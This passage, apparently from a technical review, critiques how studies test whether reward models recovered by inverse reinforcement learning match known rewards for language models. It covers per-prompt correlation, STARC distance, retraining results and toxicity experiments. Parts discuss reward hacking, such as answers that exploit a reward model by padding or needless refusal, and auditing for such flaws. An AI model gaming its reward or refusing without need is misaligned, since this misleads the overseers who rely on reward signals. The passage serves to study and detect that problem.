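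These constants are harmless when someone trains on the reward. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a common training method that subtracts the average reward of other answers to the same prompt from each answer's reward, which cancels any constant they share. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise defines an answer's advantage as its reward minus the expected reward for the prompt.

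The constants do affect a correlation calculated over all prompts together. In this example, the recovered reward gets every preference wrong:

| Prompt | Answer | True reward | Recovered reward | True, minus prompt mean | Recovered, minus prompt mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 11 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | B | 11 | 10 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | A | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

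The correlation between the true and recovered rewards is 0.98, because both are much higher for the first prompt than for the second. After subtracting each prompt's mean, the correlation is −1. Pooling prompts can just as easily make a correct ranking look wrong. Recovered rewards of 0 and 1 for the first prompt and 10 and 11 for the second get every preference within each prompt right, but their pooled correlation with the true reward is −0.98.

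Rank-based scores have the same problem. With 100 prompts of this kind, each at a clearly different level, the recovered reward would order 99.5% of all pairs of answers correctly, because only 100 of the 19,900 pairs share a prompt. The top 10% of answers would also be the same under both rewards. Subtracting each prompt's mean first, or comparing only answers to the same prompt, solves this. STARC's value-adjusted levelling subtracts the same mean when a task has only one step.

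### Recovering five reward models

Beigi and colleagues trained the language model Llama-2-7B on each of five published reward models. They then recovered each reward from about 50,000 comparisons, using a separate network of 98 million parameters and three random seeds. They warn that training on a recovered reward may not give the same result as training on the true one, even when the two are highly correlated, because the rewards may differ where training is most sensitive to them. They therefore trained the base model again on each recovered reward, with the same settings they had used for the published rewards.

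In the table, the reward gap is the expert's true reward minus the retrained model's, and the KL divergence is between the same two models. The win rate is how often GPT-4, acting as judge, chose the retrained model's answer over the expert's.

| Known reward model | Rank correlation | Pairwise accuracy | Reward gap | KL divergence | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 0.13 | 0.025 | 48.5% |
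| RM-Ultra | 0.89 | 87.8% | 0.06 | 0.021 | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 0.16 | 0.028 | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 0.10 | 0.023 | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 0.26 | 0.034 | 45.8% |

All five measures rank the reward models in the same order, so in this experiment a higher correlation went with a better retrained policy. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and Beigi and colleagues don't say whether they pooled the correlations over prompts. Pairwise accuracy is easier to trust if each pair shares a prompt, in which case the recovered rewards reversed about one preference in seven.

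The retraining results look less impressive when compared with the base model. In a comparison of methods, the base model's KL divergence from the expert was only 0.046, and retraining on the recovered reward reduced it to 0.024, about half of an already small difference. The true reward rose from 2.15 for the base model to 4.41 after retraining, while the expert scored 4.55, so the retrained model recovered 94% of the expert's gain over the base model. The paper's text gives 96–99%. Dividing 4.41 by 4.55 gives 97%, but that ratio depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point.

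The same comparison includes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward network. DPO serves as a control, much as behavioural cloning does on robot tasks. It came closer to the expert on every measure, with a true reward of 4.52 and a win rate of 49.6%.

### Recovering a toxicity classifier

Three related studies use a simpler true reward, a classifier that penalises toxic text. In the earliest, *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues used Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. In a small demonstration, they trained the smaller model to complete sentences with inoffensive adjectives, then fitted a reward that preferred these completions to the ones it produced before training. The recovered reward had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90. Its Kendall rank correlation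 with the true reward was 0.40, but even perfect separation of the two groups would have scored only about 0.5 to 0.7, because the true reward differs within each group only by random noise.

The main experiment is weaker evidence. It appears to have fitted the reward to 1,500 human-labelled sentences from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset rather than to the trained model's answers. If so, it mostly tested whether a classifier can learn toxicity from labelled examples. The main reported accuracies, 84% and 89%, also measure agreement with human labels, not with the known reward.

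In the paper's appendix, the larger model's recovered reward agreed with the known reward on whether a sentence was toxic for 72.0% of 500 held-out sentences. A failed reward that called every sentence non-toxic agreed on 64.2%, only about eight points lower than the successful one. In 14.6% of cases, the recovered reward matched the human label and the known reward didn't. Joselowitz and colleagues count these cases in the recovered reward's favour, but they are errors in a test of how well it recovers the known reward.

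Bou and colleagues fitted a probability distribution over rewards, using models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. Their reward is a weighted sum of text features, R(o) = θᵀφ(o). The probability that the expert's answer beats the base model's is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards. This has the same form as the IR³ formula with one base answer instead of four. Features that both answers share cancel out, so the data contain no direct evidence about the weights of those features.

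On the toxicity task, the recovered reward ranked the expert's answer above the base model's in 75% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a helpfulness task with a different reward model, the figure was about 73% for both models. Even a perfectly recovered reward could score below 100%, because the expert sometimes gives the worse answer. A better test would check whether the recovered and true rewards rank the same answer higher in each pair.

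They split the data into five rounds and used each round's result as the starting point for the next. The final distribution over rewards was much narrower than one fitted in a single round, although pairwise accuracy was almost the same (0.752 versus 0.760). They interpret the narrowing as evidence of reduced ambiguity. However, exact Bayesian updating gives the same distribution whether the data arrive together or in batches, so the difference must come from unequal amounts of data or from the approximation they used. A narrow distribution can also be centred on the wrong reward.

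Retraining with the recovered rewards was more informative. The first round's reward led Llama-3.2-1B to produce broken fragments such as "Edit. And", while rewards from later rounds produced fluent answers and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. The fragments are useless to any user, but a toxicity classifier doesn't measure coherence and might also score them well. A report should therefore give their score under the true reward before attributing them to poor reward recovery.

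Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, gave extra weight to pairs that the recovered reward ranked wrongly or nearly tied. One version finds these pairs from the reward's own scores, and another also uses toxicity labels. For Pythia-410M, they report F1, which measures how well the reward classifies toxic text, and a distance from the true reward:

| Method | F1 (higher is better) | Distance (lower is better) |
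|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Maximum margin, failures from labels | 0.749 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy, failures from labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Maximum margin, failures from own scores | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy, failures from own scores | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The two methods with the best F1 scores have the worst distances. The paper's text says the version without labels has the lowest distance, but its table shows the opposite. Only the versions with labels beat the standard methods on distance, and in a known-reward test those labels reveal part of the reward that the method is supposed to recover.

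Patel and colleagues call their distance STARC, but it subtracts one overall mean instead of a mean for each prompt. In the two-prompt example above, a reward that reverses every preference would have a distance of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 2, which is better than any result in the table. Subtracting a mean for each prompt would give a distance of 2.

### What the retraining tests can establish

All four studies optimised the recovered reward afresh, which makes them stronger than tests that only compare scores on existing text. They differ in what they held back and how they measured the result:

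| Study | Text held out from reward learning | Measure after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Beigi and colleagues | Not stated | True reward, KL divergence, GPT-4's preferences |
| Joselowitz and colleagues | 500 sentences | Toxicity on two datasets |
| Bou and colleagues | High-risk prompts | Toxicity and training curves |
| Patel and colleagues | Prompts, and human-labelled comments | Toxicity |

Retraining a model on a recovered reward is informative only if training on the true reward makes a clear difference. In Joselowitz and colleagues' larger model, the true reward lowered the probability of toxic output only from 23.7% to 22.2%. The recovered reward gave 22.3%, and a reward recovered from a failed RLHF run gave 23.6%. This whole range is about as wide as the reported variation between seeds, so the close match between the true and recovered rewards is weak evidence of success. Patel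 and colleagues found a clearer contrast on SmolLM2-360M, where toxicity was about 4% with the true reward, 6% with their method and 9% with standard IRL.

A second model used as a judge measures something different from the true reward. Suppose the true reward is a reward model that wrongly favours long answers, and the recovered reward misses this flaw. The retrained model will write shorter answers, and GPT-4 may rate them as highly as the expert's, or higher. A win rate near 50% would then hide the error that an auditor most wants to find. Scoring the answers with the true reward is a better test, and the designer can do this for any answer.

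Beigi and colleagues come closest to testing whether a recovered reward reveals such flaws. They divided the reward into interpretable features and looked for those that were unusually strong in answers known to exploit the reward model, for example by padding or needless refusal. A score based on these features separated exploiting answers from others with an area under the curve of 0.86 to 0.91, where 0.5 is chance. But the method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the flaw, so this result doesn't show that it would find one nobody had anticipated.

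Training on any substitute reward rests on the premise, stated in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), that increasing a good substitute should also increase the true reward. These experiments test that premise under mild conditions, because retraining starts from the same base model and the usual KL penalty keeps its answers close to those from which the reward was recovered. A transfer test could use a different base model, prompts on new subjects or a weaker penalty. In such cases, the uncertainty of the reward recovered by Bou and colleagues' method could serve as a warning. When they inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, this uncertainty identified the affected answers with an area under the curve of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with less than 0.6 for the toxicity classifier's score.
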